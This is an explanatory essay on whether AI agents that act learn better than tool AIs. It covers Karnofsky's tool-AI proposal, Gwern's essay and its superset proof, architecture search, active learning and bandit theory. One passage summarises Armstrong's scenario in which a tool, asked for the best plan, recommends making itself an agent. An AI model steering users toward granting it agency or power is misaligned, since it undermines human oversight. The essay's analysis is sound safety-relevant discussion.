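# Do AI agents that act and learn from outcomes learn better than passive tool AIs?

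## What is a tool, what is an agent, and what does the argument claim?

A tool AI computes an answer and reports it, and people decide whether to act on it. An agent AI chooses and carries out actions to bring about some outcome. Since about 2011, writers on AI safety have discussed tools as a way to get the benefits of very capable AI without letting it act in the world. One objection is that tools would end up less intelligent, because a system that acts and sees the results can gather better data than one that only studies what people give it, and so will learn more. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) is the best-known version of this objection and uses the Go program AlphaGo as a main example.

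Gwern illustrates a tool with the kind of predictor a drug company might use. Suppose the company has records of a hundred thousand compounds, each marked with whether it proved useful in patients. It trains a system on those records, and the system then estimates the probability that each new chemical structure will work. Doctors run the trials.

Now suppose the company connects a similar predictor, perhaps one with the same neural network, to an automated laboratory. The system picks a compound, the laboratory makes and tests it, and the system adds the result to its data before picking again. If its predictions leave unclear whether a certain ring structure makes molecules toxic, it can order tests of two molecules that differ only in that ring. The predictor trained on old records can learn from that comparison only if those records already include it.

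### Karnofsky's proposal

Holden Karnofsky proposed tool AI in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), when he was co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. The essay is a long critique of the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He posted it on the forum LessWrong, whose *Tool AI* page dates it to 11 May 2012. (Gwern's essay misdates it to May 2013.) The institute's staff expected a general AI to have a utility function, a numerical score for outcomes, and to act to maximize that score. Karnofsky objected that they had overlooked the more ordinary possibility of a tool AI.

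Karnofsky's example was Google Maps. The program scores several routes on things like distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another. The program does not control the car, and Karnofsky saw no reason why it would trick the driver into accepting its suggestion. He thought nearly all existing software worked this way or easily could.

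He then wrote the difference out as two short sets of instructions. Both start with the same step: using the existing dataset D, calculate which action A would maximise some quantity P. In symbols, both compute

A\* = argmax over a of P̂(a | D),

where P̂(a | D) is the value of P that the system predicts for action a on the strength of D. A tool then summarises the calculation for the user, including the likely consequences of A\* and the other actions that scored well. An agent executes A\*. Wherever programmers can separate the calculation from what follows it, they can choose which ending to write.

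The idea goes back to an exchange the year before with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported the institute (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). In it, Karnofsky sketched a "Google Maps AGI" (artificial general intelligence) in a few lines of code. The program loops over all possible actions, predicts the outcome of each from its data, scores the outcomes and reports the best action. He wrote that only the prediction function would have to go beyond what people and computers could already do. Tallinn pointed out that anyone could turn this tool into an agent by adding a small master program that keeps querying the predictor and acts on the answers. Karnofsky thought this was probably right.

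Karnofsky's sketch also assumes that the data is fixed, and the learning argument depends on dropping that assumption. His comparison covers one calculation on one dataset. But once an agent has executed A\*, it can observe an outcome o that was not in D, and the next calculation can run on D together with the pair (A\*, o). After a thousand rounds, the agent and the tool no longer share even the first step, because they are computing from different data. A tool's dataset can also grow if people follow its advice and record what happens, but people then control what enters the record.

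Karnofsky considered a related objection, that a system might need to collect data to score its options, and that collecting data is itself a kind of action. He answered that a tool takes its data, D, as given, perhaps with a small set of safe, pre-approved ways to look things up. If more data would help, the tool can report what to collect and why. People could later drop some of the human review, one domain at a time, as the proposals proved sound. His answer addressed danger and left open how much slower such a system would learn. It still describes a useful intermediate case, in which a tool influences what data it receives by proposing experiments for people to run.

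In the 2011 emails, Karnofsky made two remarks about trial and error that are in some tension. He doubted that anyone could build a general intelligence by trial and error, since outside a game with known rules this would seem to need a perfect simulation of the whole world. He also doubted that even a very capable tool could improve its own prediction algorithm, because the human version came from millions of years of trial and error in the real world, a method the tool would not have. Although Karnofsky proposed tools, his second remark is close to the learning argument.

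By 2016 Karnofsky had moved further. He wrote in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* that with reinforcement learning it might be much easier and faster to build an effective agent than an effective tool, though he still saw some potential in tools. In his published summary, *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016), he added that he no longer thought the tool-agent distinction was a likely reason why AI experts were unworried about the risks. His claim about agents concerns engineering effort, and an agent that was easier to build could still know no more than a finished tool.

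### Learning from records and learning from action

The argument depends on a few terms from machine learning.

In supervised learning, a system trains on examples that each pair an input x (such as a chemical structure) with the correct label y (useful or not). Training adjusts the system until its predictions f(x) are, on average, close to the labels. This is usually passive learning, because someone else chose the compounds and ran the tests.

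Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system without showing it the correct actions. The system takes an action in some situation and receives a reward, a number measuring how well things went. Its policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each situation. Training strengthens behaviour that earns reward, usually counting the total over a whole sequence of actions, so an action that earns little immediately can get credit for a later success. For example, a robot arm might receive 1 when it lifts a cup and 0 otherwise. The training procedure then has to determine which of several hundred small movements affected the result.

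An RL system that only repeats what has worked so far may never find anything better, so it also needs to explore, which means taking some actions partly to find out what they lead to. If the automated laboratory spent every test on the compound with the highest predicted chance of success, it would probably get more hits this month than if it explored, but it would keep testing similar compounds.

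RL can be online or offline. In online RL, the learner gathers new data with its current policy as it trains, so the data changes as the policy improves. In offline RL, also called batch RL, the learner works only from a fixed record of past actions and their results. For example, an offline learner given ten years of a hospital's treatment decisions and patient outcomes might estimate that a rarely used drug does better than the usual one, but it could not give the drug to more patients to check.

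A system can learn from outcomes without acting, as in offline RL. It can also choose its data without receiving rewards. In active learning, a system picks which unlabelled examples a person should label next, and its only action is that request. Discussions of tools and agents often blur these distinctions. Gwern, for example, introduces tools as systems confined to supervised learning or to unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in unlabelled data. Karnofsky's definition does not depend on how a system was trained. By his definition, a Go program that learned through online RL, by playing millions of games against itself, is a tool if it now only displays recommended moves to a human player.

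### Three claims that people run together

"Agents beat tools" can mean at least three things, and Gwern asserts all of them.

*Agents act better.* Gwern calls this true by definition, since a tool does not act at all. The fair comparison is between an agent and a tool whose advice a person carries out, and the person adds delay and mistakes. The agent can act better without having learned more. If both systems used the same trained network and neither learned any further, the agent would still be faster because it doesn't have to wait for approval.

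The claim that agents learn better is about what a system can predict or work out after training. One way to test it is to take an agent, switch off its ability to act, and ask it and a tool the same questions. If the agent gives better answers than the tool, and the two had comparable resources, acting helped it learn.

*Agents win in the market.* According to this claim, companies, armies and private users will choose agents, and anyone who sticks to tools will fall behind.

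Each claim can be true without the others. A self-driving car with frozen software acts without learning. A laboratory might train an excellent predictor through its own experiments and then sell only the predictions. A weaker learner might outsell a stronger one because it costs less, or because the law requires a doctor's signature on every decision. The question of whether agents learn better than tools is about the learning claim. The market claim is supposed to follow from it, but could also be true because agents act better, even if they don't learn better.

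*Tools want to become agents* (Armstrong, 2014) has a confusingly similar name but makes a different argument. In its scenario, a user asks a tool for the best plan to reach some goal. The AI itself is the user's most powerful resource, so for almost any goal the best plan may amount to "turn me into an agent with that goal". This worry is about what a clever planner would recommend. It would apply even to a tool that had already learned everything it needed, and it gives no reason to think that agents learn faster.

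David Silver, a leading researcher on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, defend the learning claim in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They predict that a new generation of agents will reach superhuman ability by learning mostly from experience. They argue that progress from supervised learning on human data alone is "demonstrably slowing", so further progress needs data that improves as the agent does (quoted in VentureBeat's *The era of experience will unleash self-learning AI agents across the web*).

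Silver has since founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, based on this view. He regards language models as fundamentally limited because they are built on human knowledge, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round*. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company had a valuation of $5 billion by September 2026. The valuation reflects investors' confidence and is not evidence that the view is correct.

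### The learning argument in five steps

Set out in order, the argument has three premises and two conclusions.

1. **Data points differ in value.** In Gwern's words, "not all data is created equal". After ten thousand molecules from one chemical family, another from the same family teaches a predictor almost nothing, while a single molecule from an untested family may correct a whole region of its predictions. The value of an example depends on what the learner has already seen. Hardly anyone disputes this premise, but its size matters: if most examples are about equally informative, choosing among them gains little.

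2. **A learner that acts can obtain the valuable ones.** For this the learner needs some idea of where the informative examples lie before it has seen them, and the means to go and get them. Both can be missing. A robot arm that starts with random movements will almost never grip anything, and at that stage its own experience is as poor as a random dataset. In medicine, ethics and money rule out many of the most informative experiments.

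3. **A fixed dataset cannot supply them.** A tool, Gwern writes, "merely gives its best guess on the static current dataset". Records of expert behaviour have a particular weakness, since experts avoid the worst mistakes and so leave few examples of what follows from them. The difficulty is the word "cannot". It may mean that no fixed dataset could do the job, however large, or only that the datasets people actually have fall short. Much depends on coverage, that is, on how well a dataset includes the situations and actions that matter for good behaviour. A large enough record may contain the results of a great many experiments that other people ran.

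4. **So the agent learns more.** "More" might mean reaching the same accuracy with fewer examples, or reaching a higher level in the end, however much data each side has. Gwern's claim is mainly the latter. He concedes that agents may need more data in some respects and much more computation in training, and holds that their eventual performance is better. At any given budget, then, the conclusion follows only if the better data is worth more than it costs to collect.

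5. **So tools fall behind.** This takes an extra assumption about competition, namely that the better learner also makes the better product. It further assumes that the makers of tools cannot get an agent's knowledge second-hand. If they can train a tool on the records that an agent leaves behind, or on the agent's answers, then agents could be the better learners and tools could still keep up.

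## What does the 2016 essay argue, and does its proof hold?

The five steps above are mostly about data. Gwern's essay claims more broadly that almost everything a learning system does involves choices, and that the system will do better if it learns to make those choices itself. The economic part of the essay is short. In the much longer part headed "Intelligence", Gwern argues that a system can learn how to compute, how to train and what to study by the same methods it uses to learn to act in the world. On this view, even a system that only answers questions would answer them better if it were more like an agent.

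### Five levels of action

Gwern sorts these choices into levels, starting inside the network and moving outwards.

The innermost choices are those a network makes while computing a single answer. His main example is attention, which lets a network concentrate on some parts of its input. A translation network with attention can focus on the source words most relevant to the next word it produces. Other networks control how many steps of computation they use on an input. Their designers have to penalize each extra step, since otherwise the networks would use as many steps as possible on every problem.

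The next level is training. A network learns by gradient descent, a long series of small adjustments to its parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour), each of which reduces its error on a small batch of examples. Engineers usually set the size of these adjustments in advance, but some researchers have trained a second network to set it during training.

A system might also choose its training data. Gwern imagines an image classifier that gets 99 photos of dogs and one of a cat, and learns to answer "dog" every time. It would do better with 50 of each, and better still if it could ask for the photos it needed. He cites work on an RL agent that searches YouTube for the most useful training videos.

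The fourth level is the design of the network, such as how many layers it has and what each layer does. Engineers often choose a design by trial and error. An RL system can do the same by proposing designs and receiving a reward when the resulting networks are accurate.

The outermost level is action in an environment. The example is AlphaGo, which trained on human games and then became superhuman by playing against itself.

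Gwern sees no sharp boundary anywhere between a system's core and the far edge of its environment, and he argues that the more of the layers in between a system can model and control, the more it can do. He applies this to image classifiers, saying that a classifier does better if it has attention, if it can request particular images, or if it was designed by an RL agent rather than by people.

His explanation rests partly on the unequal value of data and partly on the number of possible action sequences. With ten options at each step, there are 10²⁰ sequences of twenty steps. A system that acts at random will almost never find a good one, and will almost never repeat one it does find. A system that learns as it goes can return to a promising sequence and try variations on it. This is a good reason to expect agents to be better at learning long tasks like gripping a cup, but it has little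 bearing on attention or on the size of training adjustments.

### The superset proof

Gwern also offers what he calls a "trivial proof". An agent can always choose only to report answers, as a tool does. So it can do at least as well as the tool, and better where actions help.

To write this out, let T be the set of all tools that someone could build, let A be the set of all agents, and let V(s) be a score for how well system s performs. Since an agent that never acts is equivalent to a tool, A includes everything in T. Therefore

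max over A of V(s) ≥ max over T of V(s).

Adding options to a set can't lower its maximum, so the inequality is correct. Gwern attaches two conditions to the argument, which are that the agent has enough data to learn to stop acting in environments where action doesn't help, and a horizon long enough for exploration to be worthwhile. Suppose a laboratory uses 200 tests on exploration, and what it learns saves one test on every later project. The exploration saves tests overall only if the laboratory completes more than 200 later projects.

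The sign in the formula means "at least as good as", which allows for a tie. Gwern acknowledges that someone could accept the proof and still believe that the best tool and the best agent are equally intelligent. Only the examples can show that agents are ahead.

What the proof shows also depends on what V measures. If V measures results in the world, the proof supports the claim that agents act better, which Gwern already considers true by definition. To support the claim that agents learn better, V has to measure how well a system answers questions. The inequality still holds, but a different agent may now rank highest. An automated laboratory rewarded for each successful drug might do very well from one family of compounds while learning little about most of chemistry. To answer questions better than a tool, an agent has to direct its actions at finding things out.

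The proof's main weakness is that it compares the best possible systems, and nobody gets to pick the best possible system. People get whatever training finds with the data and computing power they have. Call the difference between the best agent and the one that training actually produces g(A), and the same difference for tools g(T). Then

V(trained agent) − V(trained tool) = [max over A of V − max over T of V] − [g(A) − g(T)].

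The proof guarantees that the first bracket is not negative but establishes nothing about the second. A larger set of possibilities is usually harder to search, so g(A) will often be larger than g(T). The agent does better only if the gain from its extra options exceeds the loss from the extra difficulty of learning to use them. Gwern's two conditions in effect assume that learning continues until this difficulty no longer matters.

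The same problem is familiar in statistics. Every straight line is a ninth-degree polynomial with the higher coefficients set to zero, so the best ninth-degree polynomial describes any relationship at least as well as the best straight line. But if someone fits both to ten noisy measurements of a roughly linear trend, the polynomial will pass through every point, swing wildly between them and make much worse predictions. With ten thousand measurements, it would predict about as well as the line.

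So the proof shows that an agent's best possible performance is at least as good as a tool's. Whether agents get closer to it in practice is an empirical question, and two of Gwern's examples now have a long enough history to help answer it.

### Attention without agency

Attention has become even more important since 2016 because it is the central mechanism of the Transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's large language models. But a Transformer does very little that people would normally call action when it learns to use attention.

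For each position i in a text, the network computes a score s(i, j) for every position j that it can look at. It then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1,

w(i, j) = exp(s(i, j)) / Σₖ exp(s(i, k)),

and takes the average of the information at those positions, using these weights. Moving a little weight from one word to another changes the output a little. Calculus therefore gives the direction in which to adjust each parameter so that the next prediction is slightly better. In pretraining this is ordinary gradient descent on a fixed body of text. The network receives no reward and doesn't explore. It never looks at one word to find out what will happen, because it looks at all the available words at once and gives some of them more weight.

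Some earlier attention systems chose a single place to look. Researchers trained them by RL because an all-or-nothing choice can't be adjusted smoothly, but the version of attention that can be adjusted smoothly became standard. Gwern describes the same two options for networks with an external memory, whose designers either find a way to pass gradients through a lookup or resort to RL.

Gwern was therefore right that networks benefit from treating parts of their input differently, but tools can benefit from this too. A Transformer that predicts the next word and displays it leaves every action to people, so it is a tool in Karnofsky's sense, and attention improved it.

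The essay also stretches the idea of an agent in the other direction. In a footnote, Gwern suggests that Google Maps, Karnofsky's main example of a tool, might be a "secret agent". Google presumably keeps testing changes on users to increase traffic and advertising revenue, and drivers who follow the suggested routes alter the traffic that the program then measures. This is partly right, because real outcomes do feed back into the product. But if Google Maps is an agent and attention is a form of action, hardly any systems still count as tools. The claim that agents learn better than tools would then be true mainly because of how Gwern uses the word "agent".

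### How architecture search turned out

Automated design of networks is a fairer test, because it began as RL in the full sense, with actions, rewards and exploration. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) trained a controller network to describe another network one choice at a time, picking the height, width and number of filters in one layer before moving to the next. (A filter is a small pattern detector that the network slides across an image.) They built each network the controller described and trained it on 45,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photos in ten categories. The controller's reward was the cube of that network's accuracy on another 5,000 images.

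After each batch of m networks, they adjusted the controller's parameters θ in the direction

(1/m) Σₖ Σₜ ∇ log P(aₜ | earlier choices; θ) · (Rₖ − b),

where aₜ is the controller's t-th choice in designing network k, Rₖ is that network's reward and b is a running average of earlier results. If a network did better than the recent average, the choices that led to it became more likely, and if it did worse, they became less likely.

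Zoph and Le ran this on 800 graphics processors and trained 12,800 networks. The best design, after they enlarged it by hand, misclassified 3.65% of test images, compared with 3.74% for a similar human design and 3.46% for another version of that human design. So the RL system roughly tied with human experts. On a second task, predicting words, it found better designs than random search did.

One result from these experiments bears directly on the superset proof. Zoph and Le first fixed the stride (how far a filter moves at each step) at 1, then in another run let the controller choose 1, 2 or 3. The second controller had every option the first had, since it could have picked 1 every time, but its network had a higher error rate, 6.01% against 5.50%. Zoph and Le attribute the difficulty to the larger search space. This is only one comparison, and the second network was also smaller, which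 has its own advantages. When they added new functions in the word-prediction task, results stayed about the same. Still, the stride result is what one would expect if the extra options made learning harder by more than they helped.

For a year or two, RL looked like the right method. *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (2017) reports that, with equal computing resources, the best network found by RL was over 1% more accurate on CIFAR-10 than the best found by random search. RL's top five and top 25 networks were also more accurate on average.

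*Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018) later compared RL with a simpler method, an evolutionary algorithm, on the same search space. Each method ran five times and tested 20,000 networks per run. The evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of 100 networks. At each step it draws 25 at random, copies the most accurate of them with one random change, trains the copy and discards the oldest network in the population. It has no controller and learns no policy. Both methods beat random search. Evolution found more accurate networks early on, but by the end the two methods were about equally accurate, and the evolved networks needed less computation to run.

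Random search turned out to be stronger than earlier comparisons had suggested. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) picked designs at random, dropped the weak ones partway through training, and compared the results with those published for ENAS, a successor to Zoph and Le's RL method that needs less compute. On CIFAR-10, random search had an error rate of 2.85% and ENAS had 2.89%. On word prediction, random search had a perplexity of 56.4 and ENAS had 56.3. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better.

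DARTS still did better than this version of random search. It blends all the possible components instead of choosing between them, so gradient descent can tune the mixture. Attention had removed the need for RL in much the same way. But when Li and Talwalkar let all their random designs share one set of trained weights, random search roughly matched DARTS on images and did better than any earlier architecture search on text.

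When White, Safari and colleagues surveyed the field in *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), researchers had largely moved away from RL. It had done worse in direct comparisons than evolution and Bayesian optimisation, which uses a statistical model of the results so far to choose the next design to test. They also explain why random search can do so well. With k tries, it should find a design in the top 100/k per cent of the search space, so 200 tries should reach the top half per cent. That is enough if experts have already filled the space with good designs, but random search does badly in large and varied spaces. Much of the apparent success of automated search had therefore come from the people who designed the search space.

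Language models can now take over some of that work. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, Jeong, Kim and Kim (2026) had a language model propose designs, receive their results and propose more, for up to 160 trials. The model then turned its best design into a set of interchangeable parts, which a conventional algorithm searched. The full system beat published results, including expert designs, on 11 of 17 small and medium-sized tasks. Evolution had no clear advantage over random search when searching the parts, with each winning three of the six tasks used to compare them. A third method, a variant of DARTS with untuned settings, did much worse on two of the six.

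The same experiments show how much a narrow menu can help. On a task of recognising tiled photos, random search had an error rate of 11.3% after 160 trials with the language model's menu. With a far more general set of designs, the error rate was still 69.1% after 1,000 trials. The comparison somewhat overstates the menu's benefit, since the model had already used trials to find its starting design and had also chosen the training settings.

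Trial and error can still help, despite this history. Evolution and Bayesian optimisation both use the results of earlier trials to decide what to try next. Jeong and colleagues' language model also improved a lot through its trials. Its error rate on the tiled photos fell from 69.6% with its first working design to 11.2% by the end of its own search, though part of that improvement would come from keeping the best of many attempts. The history undermines the more specific claim that a system trained by RL should direct the search.

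Even where these searches succeeded, most of what they produced were tools. An image classifier that an RL agent designed still only labels images.

### The essay's qualifications and later additions

Gwern calls RL "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch", though he also considers it the least bad way to learn to control something complex. He concedes that learned choices require extra computation in training and make a system harder to implement. They could increase or decrease the amount of data a system needs, because good choices reduce the examples needed for each part of the task, but learning to make them also uses data.

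His claim is about eventual performance, and he expects the advantage to grow as hardware improves and tasks get harder. This fits the proof, which also works best with nearly unlimited data and computing power. But his claim doesn't specify how long the advantage takes to appear. In architecture search, researchers switched methods before RL showed any lasting lead.

The essay has also changed since 2016. Gwern must have added the discussion of the Transformer later, along with a 2019 remark about YouTube's use of RL and comments on the language models GPT-3 and GPT-4. He must also have added a January 2019 prediction by the AI researcher François Chollet that automated search would replace all the design and training tricks of 2015–2019 within ten years. The current wording of other passages, including the proof, is harder to date. The five levels don't depend on the additions, since Gwern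 can support each of them with work from 2016 or earlier. He has added many later papers on architecture search, including Real and colleagues' work on evolution, but has kept his claim that networks designed by RL agents will beat handmade ones.

### Choosing data and acting on an environment

One way to separate the levels is to ask whether an action gives the system information that its existing data doesn't contain. Attention and better choices of training adjustments only help a system get more out of the data it already has. Architecture search is similar, since all 12,800 of Zoph and Le's image networks trained on the same 45,000 photos. A company that wanted only tools could use all these techniques and still leave every decision about the outside world to people.

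Gwern's third level includes both reworking old data and collecting new data. A classifier that trains more often on its few cat photos is reworking old data. If it requests a label for a new photo it selects, it gains a fact it could not have worked out for itself. Acting on an environment goes further because the system can create a situation nobody has recorded, as when the automated laboratory makes and tests a new compound.

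Go is an awkward example of learning from outcomes, because AlphaGo already had the rules, and in principle everything it learned by playing itself followed from them. Those games produced positions that were missing from the records of human games, and AlphaGo's advantage came from using computation to find which positions were worth studying, without any new facts from the outside world.

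## How much does it help a learner to choose its own data?

The benefit of choosing data is easiest to measure in active learning, because the system's only action is to ask a person or an instrument for labels. Theorists have shown that on some kinds of problem, a learner that chooses its data needs a hundredth as many labels as one that doesn't, while on others it needs almost as many.

### Finding a cut-off on a line

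Suppose engineers want to know the load at which a certain kind of bolt breaks. Call the lightest load 0 and the heaviest 1, and assume every bolt holds below some cut-off w and breaks at w or above. Each test gives one label, 0 for "held" or 1 for "broke". A learner that estimates the cut-off as ŵ will be wrong about every load between ŵ and w. If loads are spread evenly, its error rate is |ŵ − w|, and the aim is to get this below some small number ε.

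A passive learner receives the results of tests at random loads. It can conclude only that w lies between the heaviest load that held and the lightest that broke, so it needs some tests to land very close to w. The chance that n random tests all miss a strip of width ε just above w is

(1 − ε)ⁿ ≈ e^(−εn).

For ε = 0.001, there is a 37% chance that a thousand tests all miss the strip, and a 5% chance that three thousand do. The learner therefore needs on the order of 1/ε labels, or about 1,000.

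An active learner can use binary search. It first tests 0.5, and if the bolt holds, w must be higher, so it tests 0.75 next. Each result halves the range that could contain w. After k tests the range has width 2⁻ᵏ, so the learner needs about log₂(1/ε) labels to reach error ε. Ten labels are enough for ε = 0.001, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. For an error of one in a million, binary search needs 20 labels and random testing needs about a million.

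The difference arises because most random tests soon become useless. After 500 of them, the range that could contain w is about 1/250 wide on average, so the next random test has a 249 in 250 chance of giving a result the learner could already predict. Planning the tests in advance would not solve this, since an evenly spaced grid would also need about 1,000 tests. Binary search needs far fewer because it picks each test after seeing the last result.

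*Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles 2010) uses this example and is Gwern's source for his figures on the benefits of active learning. In Settles's version, the learner does a binary search through about 1/ε unlabelled examples, which cost little or nothing, instead of inventing its own. It therefore needs as many examples as a passive learner, but fewer labels. Settles also reports a more general result under stronger assumptions, in which the number of labels falls from the order of d/ε to d log(1/ε). Here d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a set of classifiers is by the largest number of points they can label in every possible way.

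A passive learner can also beat binary search if someone who already knows the answer picks its data. If w is 0.3217, a teacher can supply two results, one at 0.3215 and one at 0.3219, and the learner has the cut-off to within 0.001. Gwern mentions such "machine teaching" as evidence that the right data matters more than the amount. But it also shows that a fixed dataset can be better than one the learner collects for itself. Letting the learner choose is valuable when nobody yet knows which examples it needs.

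### Problems with nothing to narrow down

Binary search works because every label rules out half the remaining possibilities. *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* (Dasgupta, 2005) showed that a small change to the problem can remove this advantage.

Suppose a machine part shakes loose in only one of 1,000 equally wide bands of vibration frequency, and the learner has to find that band. Each test at a harmless frequency rules out only the band tested. To have an even chance of finding the right one, the learner must test about 500 bands, whatever order it picks. In general, it needs on the order of 1/ε labels, just as a passive learner does.

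If the band covers a fifth of all frequencies, the learner needs about five random tests to hit it. It can then find each edge to within 0.001 by binary search in about 11 tests, so it needs fewer than 30 labels in total. That total depends on the band's width, which the learner doesn't know when it starts.

Dasgupta measured this with the splitting index, ρ. It is roughly the fraction of pairs of classifiers, among those that fit the labels so far but still disagree substantially, in which a good question is certain to rule out at least one classifier, whichever label comes back. The number of labels needed is about 1/ρ, up to a factor that depends mainly on d. For the bolts ρ is 1/2, and for the narrow band it is ε.

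Balcan, Hanneke and Wortman (2008) argued that such results are less discouraging than they look. In the hard case, the band gets narrower as the required error gets smaller. But a real machine part has a band of fixed width, however accurately anyone wants to measure it. Finding the band takes a fixed number of labels, and each extra digit of accuracy then takes only a few more. They proved that active learning always needs fewer labels than passive learning once the required error is small enough, and often exponentially fewer.

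Both results matter for the second step of the learning argument, that a learner which acts can obtain the most valuable data. Choosing its own data helps a learner a great deal once it has a rough idea of where to look. But if a drug company is looking for one useful molecule among thousands, and each failure reveals nothing about the remaining molecules, an automated laboratory can do no better than test them one by one.

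### Noisy labels

Real bolts vary, so the same load will break some and not others. Near the cut-off, a single test therefore gives little information, and one unlucky result can make binary search go wrong. The learner has to repeat tests however well it chooses the loads.

Let η be the error rate of the best classifier available to the learner. It may be above zero because the labels are partly random or the classifiers are too simple. The learner now tries to get within ε of that rate. In *Active Learning in the Non-Realizable Case*, Kääriäinen (2006) proved that for some data, any active learner needs at least on the order of η²/ε² labels. In *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2009) raised this lower bound to dη²/ε². The corresponding bound for passive learning is dη/ε².

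The ratio of the two is η, so the possible saving on such data depends on the noise and not on the accuracy. Without noise, lowering ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises the advantage of binary search from about 14-fold to about 700-fold. When η is 10%, the advantage is about tenfold at both values of ε, ignoring constant factors.

The proof uses an artificial dataset in which one very common example always has the same label. The other examples are rare, and their labels are nearly random, with a slight bias one way or the other. Both active and passive learners have to work out the direction of each bias, which takes many repeated labels, and halving the bias quadruples the number needed. The active learner's only advantage is that it can stop asking about the common example. With η = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, that example makes up 76% of the data, so an active learner needs roughly a quarter as many labels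 as a passive one.

These are worst cases, and until recently it was unclear whether active learning helps with every noisy problem. *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* (Hanneke, 2025) showed that it does. For the paper's algorithm, the main term in the number of labels is always smaller than for passive learning, by a factor proportional to η. Earlier general results included an extra factor that could cancel the benefit. Choosing still doesn't help very much when η is large, such as when even the best classifier is wrong 30% of the time.

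An active learner that requests labels only for examples near its current boundary may never check a region it has misclassified, a problem that random sampling avoids. If its first few labels miss a small cluster of breakages at low loads, it can keep classifying low loads as safe. Beygelzimer and colleagues note that many earlier active learning methods could settle on the wrong classifier even with unlimited labels.

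Their solution was to give every new example a nonzero probability p of being labelled, with a higher p when the classifiers still in contention disagree about the example. A selected example counts 1/p times in training, so one that had a one in ten chance counts ten times. They tested this on images of handwritten 3s and 5s, using 2,000 for training. The method was about as accurate as a learner trained on every label, but used fewer than a third of the labels. A simpler version based on decision trees needed 65.6% of them.

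### Earning rewards and finding the best option

So far we have counted every label equally, whatever its result. An agent that acts in the world often also cares about the results of its tests, since a bad choice can lose money or harm a patient. The standard model of this is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines. There are K arms, each with an unknown average reward. At each step the learner pulls one arm and receives a random reward from it.

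There are two ways to score such a learner. Write μ\* for the average reward of the best arm and μ(a) for that of arm a. Cumulative regret is the total amount lost along the way by pulling worse arms,

Rₙ = Σₜ (μ\* − μ(aₜ)),

where aₜ is the arm pulled at step t. Simple regret ignores those losses. After n pulls the learner recommends one arm, J, and its simple regret is

rₙ = μ\* − μ(J).

*Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) illustrates the difference between cumulative and simple regret with two kinds of trial. In a trial of treatments for a severe disease, cumulative regret matters because every patient who gets the worse treatment suffers. A company testing skin cream formulas cares mainly about which one it ends up selling, so simple regret matters.

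Gwern cites their work in support of a strong claim. He writes that an adaptive bandit will lose much less reward than any non-adaptive method and will also be better at working out which arm is best. But the main theorem shows that these two goals conflict. Suppose a strategy keeps its expected cumulative regret below a constant times f(n) on every problem where each pull either pays 1 or pays nothing. Then for any three or more arms with different success rates (all below 100%), there is some order of the arms for which

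expected rₙ ≥ (Δ/2) · e^(−D·f(n)),

where Δ is the gap between the best arm and the next best, and D is a constant. The smaller f(n) is, the larger the simple regret must be.

The best strategies for earning reward have cumulative regret that grows like ln n. Putting ln n into the formula gives n⁻ᴰ, so their simple regret can shrink no faster than a power of n. If the learner pulls all the arms equally often and recommends the one with the best average, its simple regret shrinks exponentially. With enough pulls, this non-adaptive strategy is therefore better at finding the best arm.

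This happens because a strategy can only earn well if it rarely pulls arms that look bad. Suppose the best arm pays out half the time but pays nothing on its first ten pulls, which has about a one in a thousand chance of happening. A strategy designed to earn will rarely return to that arm, so it will take a long time to correct its low estimate. Equal allocation keeps pulling the arm, so later results soon outweigh the bad start.

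The theorem is about large numbers of pulls, which limits its practical importance. For moderate numbers, Bubeck and colleagues found that a reward-seeking strategy called UCB often made better recommendations than equal allocation. UCB always pulls the arm with the highest plausible average, calculated as the arm's average reward so far plus a bonus that is larger for arms with fewer pulls. When there are many arms, UCB soon concentrates on the good ones, while equal allocation spreads its pulls thinly. In simulations with 20 arms, UCB did better at moderate numbers of pulls, and equal allocation never overtook it in the range they tested. By the time equal allocation did overtake it, both methods' errors would usually be too small to matter.

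Strategies designed only to find the best arm avoid the conflict. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) describes one called Successive Rejects, which pulls all the remaining arms equally, drops the one with the worst average, and repeats this until one is left. The number of pulls it needs grows with H ln K, which is close to the best possible. Here K is the number of arms, and H is the sum of 1/Δᵢ² over all the worse arms, where Δᵢ is how far arm i falls short of the best. Suppose there are 20 arms, of which one falls short by 0.1 and 18 by 0.4. Then H is about 212 and H ln K is about 640. For a strategy that pulls every arm equally throughout, the figure is K/Δ², where Δ is the smallest gap, or 2,000. These figures leave out constant factors. Successive Rejects needs fewer pulls because it stops pulling the 18 arms that are clearly worse.

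Gwern's claim is therefore right about adaptive methods built to find things out, but it doesn't apply to every agent that learns while pursuing a reward. He also concedes that a fixed design is ideal for estimating every arm equally precisely, provided all the arms are equally noisy. This exception matters for tools because a general-purpose predictor has to answer questions about all the arms, not only the best one.

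### Choosing data in practice

One of the best practical results comes from a "robot scientist" much like the automated laboratory in Gwern's argument. Settles describes how it investigated the metabolism of yeast. For each experiment, it chose a mutant strain and a mixture of nutrients, used laboratory robots to test whether the yeast grew, and used the result to choose the next experiment. Its materials cost a third as much as those for always running the cheapest experiment, and a hundredth as much as those for running random experiments.

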